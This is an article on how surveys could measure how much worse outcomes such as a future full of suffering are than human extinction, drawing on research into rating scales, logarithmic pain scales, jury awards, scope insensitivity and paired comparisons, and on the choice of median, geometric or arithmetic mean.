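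With the new label, the strongest imaginable sensation still varies from person to person. Groups can still be compared because that sensation, perhaps a pain or a blinding light, usually has nothing to do with taste, so differences between individuals should average out. Snyder, Bartoshuk and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of the Hedonic General Labeled Magnitude Scale*, likewise state that a version measuring how much people like foods can give valid comparisons between groups, provided that people's most extreme likes and dislikes are unrelated to food.

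A survey about AI catastrophes would violate the condition, because for many respondents the worst imaginable outcome is an AI catastrophe. Two experts who consider extinction equally bad might each rate it on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Worst outcome the expert can imagine | Rating for extinction |
|---|---|
| extinction | 100 |
| a future 1,000 times as bad as extinction | 0.1 |

The second expert would appear not to mind extinction, only because she has thought about something worse. A well-known historical event such as the Second World War would be a better reference point than whatever each expert imagines.

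It would still be imperfect. The Association for Psychological Science's *On Self Reports* defends ordinary rating scales by arguing that every method has flaws, so flaws alone are no reason to give them up. It adds that Bartoshuk herself doubts researchers will ever find an ideal standard. This is a fair defense of using rating scales to compare one person's answers with each other, but not to compare different people's answers.

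### Pain on a logarithmic scale

Another proposal keeps the numbers from 0 to 10 but treats them as logarithms, so that each step multiplies the intensity. In *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, Gómez-Emilsson (2019) of the Qualia Research Institute, which studies consciousness, argues that people already use pain scales this way.

Gómez-Emilsson's argument starts from Weber's law, the principle that people notice relative rather than absolute differences. Someone who can't distinguish 100 grams from 105 can't distinguish 200 from 210 either. One explanation is that the senses compress strong signals before people experience them. Gómez-Emilsson thinks that for pleasure and pain, the experience itself covers an enormous range, and people are bad at telling intense experiences apart. As evidence, he cites the entomologist Justin Schmidt, who let more than 80 species of insects sting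 him and rated the pain on a four-point scale. A honey bee scored 2, a harvester ant 3 and a bullet ant 4. Schmidt said ten stings at one level were equal to one sting at the next, which would make one bullet ant sting as bad as a hundred honey bee stings.

Schmidt was describing his own scale, so his remark can't show how patients use theirs. He also compared numbers of stings, and a hundred stings might hurt a hundred times as much as one in total without the pain ever being a hundred times as intense.

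*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) tests the idea more directly. The hypothesis is that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter for policy. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy asked 97 adults aged 21 to 64 to compare the most painful experience they could remember with the second most painful, and to do the same for pleasure. Over half said their most intense experiences were at least twice as intense as the next. More than 85% described a larger gap than their own scores on a 0–10 scale implied. For example, scores of 10 and 9 imply that one pain was only 11% worse.

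The survey measured only the top step, from the second-worst remembered pain to the worst. If every step were a factor of two, seven steps would exceed a factor of 100, but the lower steps could be much smaller. People may also say "twice as bad" to mean "clearly worse". The sample of 97 is small, and the article describes the survey as a pilot and its support for the hypothesis as tentative.

The article also discusses opposing evidence from the Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing. Michael Plant, a researcher there, argues that people use 0–10 scales linearly by default, partly because this makes their answers easy for others to understand. In a pilot survey by the institute, 56% of participants said they used the scale this way. When the same people answered on both an 11-point and a 10,001-point scale, their average answers were consistent. That survey was about life satisfaction,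 not intense pain, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that both sides could be right, since the scale may be roughly linear up to about 8, with a wide range of extreme experiences squeezed into the last few points.

The dispute matters less for suffering risks because total suffering also depends on the number of victims. Even if no pain were more than ten times as bad as a mild one, a future with a trillion victims would contain a thousand times as much suffering as one with a billion victims suffering equally badly. A survey can therefore use a logarithmic scale for total suffering without assuming anything about how people experience pain. It only needs to explain that each additional point means ten times as much suffering. Otherwise, some respondents will read 6 as twice as bad as 3, and others as a thousand times as bad.

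### Agreement in points and disagreement in dollars

Scales with no upper limit have a drawback, as research on American juries shows. Juries can order a company to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish it and are added to the victim's compensation. To find out why these awards are so unpredictable, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas. Each person read ten short cases in which a customer had sued a company over an injury and already won $200,000 in compensation. The cases came in 28 versions, which differed in the size of the company and sometimes in the severity of the injury. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, and another rated how severely to punish the company, both from 0 to 6. A third group named an amount in dollars.

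The researchers then simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each version and using the median as the verdict. They repeated this many times and calculated the correlation between one set of 28 verdicts and another. A correlation of 1 would mean that the sets lined up perfectly.

| Type of answer | Correlation, 12-person juries | Correlation, 30-person juries |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
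| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

People agreed closely about which companies deserved more punishment. Men and women ranked the cases in almost the same order, as did rich and poor respondents. But awards for the same kind of case could differ widely. For the case with the highest median award, $2 million, 95% of the simulated juries' awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million.

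Sunstein and colleagues also converted the punishment ratings, which were on a bounded scale, into dollars with a formula fitted to the whole sample's answers. For 25 of the 28 versions, the converted ratings predicted the whole sample's median award more accurately than the dollar amounts juries named directly. In the median case, those dollar amounts had more than twice the error.

They attribute the noise to the lack of a modulus. Nobody tells jurors which misdeed deserves $100,000, so each juror picks their own unit. People who choose their own units in laboratory studies usually still agree about ratios. This table applies an example from the article to AI outcomes.

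| | Extinction | A future full of suffering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert I | 200 | 500 | 2.5 |
| Expert J | 10 | 25 | 2.5 |

The two experts agree completely, but their ratings for the second outcome differ by a factor of 20. A survey can prevent this by setting extinction at 1 for everyone, so that both would answer 2.5. *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998), a later paper on the same experiment, also describes the scatter as a familiar feature of unbounded scales rather than a peculiarity of juries.

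A modulus may not help much if it is far from what people have to judge. Sunstein and colleagues point out that jurors who knew only that $200 was the right award for a reckless act with minimal harm would still not know what to award in most cases. Extinction could be just as remote from an outcome a million times as bad. More reference points would reduce the scatter. In an experiment by Michael Saks and colleagues, people set much more consistent awards for pain and suffering when they learned what similar victims had received. But a reference point can also act as an anchor, and the resulting agreement would then be weak evidence of people's views.

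The study is good evidence that unbounded answers are noisy, but it doesn't show that bounded ratings would be better for outcomes worse than extinction. Its cases were all injuries to individual customers, and a seven-point scale was enough to tell them apart. If a survey put extinction and a future full of suffering in the same top category, respondents might agree perfectly, but their ratings wouldn't show how they compared the two.

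Taking logarithms removes part of the noise. Sunstein and colleagues accept that the logarithm of an award is fairly predictable, but object that defendants and plaintiffs "live in a world of dollars, not of log dollars". The same problem arises with expected severity, because the probability has to be multiplied by the severity itself, not its logarithm. An error of one point on a base-10 logarithmic scale therefore makes the result ten times too high or too low.

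Unlike real jurors, the participants also read brief descriptions and didn't deliberate. Exxon paid for the study while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, although the article states that the company bears no responsibility for the analysis. The funding is a reason to read the proposals for legal reform with some suspicion. It matters less for the finding about scales, which fits earlier laboratory results on loudness and brightness.

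### Do larger numbers of victims change the answer?

An open-ended number is useful only if it changes with how much is at stake. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic preferences or attitude expressions?*, argue that people who answer in dollars are mostly expressing an attitude, such as outrage or sympathy. This would explain why the answers vary so widely and why they hardly change with quantity (scope insensitivity). In an American survey, people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

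In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction this century would have to be before reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Another randomly chosen group first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million, which was meant to make them notice how much larger the stakes of extinction are. Their median answer for extinction was 9.5%.

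Humanity is about 8,000 times as large as that city. Someone who counted every life equally, and who would give the city top priority only if its destruction were otherwise certain, would have to answer 100% ÷ 8,000 = 0.0125% for humanity. The median answer was 760 times as high. People can have good reasons not to set priorities in proportion to deaths, such as doubt that governments can do much about extinction. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if such reasons canceled out nearly the whole difference in scale.

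People can also use the numbers correctly and still leave out most of what is at stake. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two or the last two. Some people read only the plain descriptions, while others also read a reminder about the long-term consequences or a description of a wonderful future if humanity survived. The table shows how many considered the difference between 80% and 100% dead greater.

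| Group | Plain description | Reminder about the long term | Wonderful future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British adults | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American adults | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | not asked | 77% |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | not asked | 95% |

Most members of the public thus initially saw extinction as only somewhat worse than a catastrophe that humanity could recover from. They counted the deaths but not the future generations who would never exist. This differs from the usual scope insensitivity, because 80% of humanity really is more people than the remaining 20%. Schubert and colleagues also tried a catastrophe that made people infertile instead of killing them. In Britain, the share who thought the last step, from 80% to 100%, was greater rose to 47%, perhaps because there were fewer immediate victims to think about. In the United States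 it rose only to 29%, which could be due to chance.

The last group in the table is the closest to AI safety researchers, though only 65 of its members answered the question about differences. They hardly needed the reminder, so a survey of specialists may depend less on such prompts than a survey of the public. For suffering risks, respondents would make the equivalent omission if they counted human victims but not artificial minds. A survey could test for both problems by asking a random half of its sample about a billion suffering minds and the other half about a trillion. If the average factors are the same, they probably reflect how horrified respondents are rather than how many minds suffer.

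### Choosing the worse of two futures

If people can't produce reliable numbers, a survey can use paired comparisons instead. Respondents see two outcomes at a time and pick the worse one, and researchers count how often they pick each one. In this invented example, 100 experts each compare four outcomes in all six possible pairs. Each outcome appears in three pairs, so it can get at most 300 votes.

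| Outcome | Votes against the outcomes below it | Votes against those above it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A future full of suffering | 80 + 95 + 100 | none above it | 275 |
| Extinction | 70 + 90 | 20 | 180 |
| Permanent world dictatorship | 60 | 5 + 30 | 95 |
| A war that kills a billion people | none below it | 0 + 10 + 40 | 50 |

The totals from paired comparisons give the ranking, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from six for four outcomes to 66 for twelve, so researchers often use best-worst scaling instead. Respondents see several outcomes at once and pick the worst and the least bad. With four outcomes, these two choices determine five of the six pairs, all but the order of the middle two. A simple score subtracts an outcome's "least bad" votes from its "worst" votes and divides the result by the number of times it appeared. An outcome that appeared 300 times, with 200 votes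 for worst and 20 for least bad, would score 0.6.

Unlike rating scales, forced choices prevent respondents from agreeing with everything or calling every outcome "extremely bad", and the results don't depend on how people interpret "strong" or "severe". When Coleman and colleagues asked Americans whether reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority", 63% agreed. When they had another sample rank it among eight issues, its average position was 5.3, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Evidently, many people who agree that an issue should come first wouldn't put it there if they had to rank other issues below it.

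The average doesn't show how much respondents disagreed about extinction. The standard deviation of its ranks was 2.7, the largest for any of the eight issues, so many people must have ranked it near the top and many others near the bottom.

A ranking also doesn't show how much worse one outcome is than another. An expert who considers a future full of suffering 1% worse than extinction and one who considers it a million times worse make the same choice. Statistical models can turn the votes into numerical scores. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, if experts vote 80 to 20 that one outcome is worse, its score is four times the other's. But that ratio depends on how the votes split, not on how much worse the experts think the outcome is. It would be only 4 if 80 experts thought a future full of suffering a million times worse than extinction and 20 disagreed, but infinite if all 100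 thought it 1% worse.

Comparing differences, as Schubert and colleagues did, reveals a little more. A survey could ask whether the step from a good future to extinction is greater or smaller than the step from extinction to a future full of suffering. If the good future has a badness of 0, extinction 1 and the future full of suffering *k*, the steps are 1 and *k* − 1. Someone who considers the second step greater puts *k* above 2.

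Asking about multiples could narrow the estimate further. Respondents might choose between one future full of suffering and the painless extinction of 10 civilizations like ours, then 100, then 1,000. If someone considers the suffering worse than 100 extinctions but not worse than 1,000, she considers it 100 to 1,000 times as bad as one extinction. This assumes that ten extinctions are ten times as bad as one, and people may not answer that way because of scope insensitivity. The method also brings back a ceiling, since the survey has to stop at some number.

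### Nine answers of 10 and one of a million

Suppose a survey does allow any factor, and ten experts estimate how many times as bad as extinction a future full of suffering would be. Nine say 10 and one says a million. There are three common ways to summarize their answers.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | middle of the ordered answers | 10 |
| Geometric mean | tenth root of 10^9 × 1,000,000 | about 32 |
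| Arithmetic mean | (9 × 10 + 1,000,000) ÷ 10 | 100,009 |

The median would still be 10 if the expert who answered a million had instead said 11 or a trillion. Ignoring the size of that answer makes sense if it is a typing error or a protest, but not if it is the considered view of the one person who has studied the subject.

The geometric mean averages orders of magnitude. The nine experts each contribute 1 and the last contributes 6, for an average of 1.5, and 10^1.5 is about 32. Using the geometric mean is reasonable if the experts are estimating the same factor and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. But here they may disagree about values and not be estimating the same thing.

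The arithmetic mean is the right choice if one thinks each expert has a 10% chance of being correct and wants the expected factor. But it assumes that extinction is the same fixed unit for all of them, and the choice of unit can change the result greatly. Suppose the survey had instead set the future full of suffering at 1 and asked how bad extinction is in comparison. Nine of the same experts would answer 0.1, and one would answer 0.000001. The arithmetic mean of these answers is about 0.09, which makes the future full of suffering only about 11 times as bad as extinction, compared with 100,009 times when extinction is the unit. The median and the geometric mean give consistent results whichever outcome is the unit.

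The choice of summary statistic can reverse a priority. If extinction has a probability of 5% and the future full of suffering 0.1%, the expected severity of extinction is 0.05. That of the future full of suffering is 0.01 with the median, 0.03 with the geometric mean and 100 with the arithmetic mean. Extinction is therefore the more important problem with the median or geometric mean, but with the arithmetic mean, the future full of suffering has 2,000 times the expected severity of extinction.

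Survey organizers should therefore publish the full distribution of answers, for example as the number of respondents in each power of ten, with separate counts for "not worse", "infinitely worse" and "can't compare them". Readers would then see that no expert gave an answer near 32 or 100,009, and that the arithmetic mean depends almost entirely on one person. The organizers could also ask that person to explain their answer.

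Better still, researchers could release each respondent's probability and severity estimates together, without names. The expert who gives a severity factor of a million may think such a future is practically impossible. Multiplying her factor by the other nine experts' probability would then give a number that none of the ten believes.
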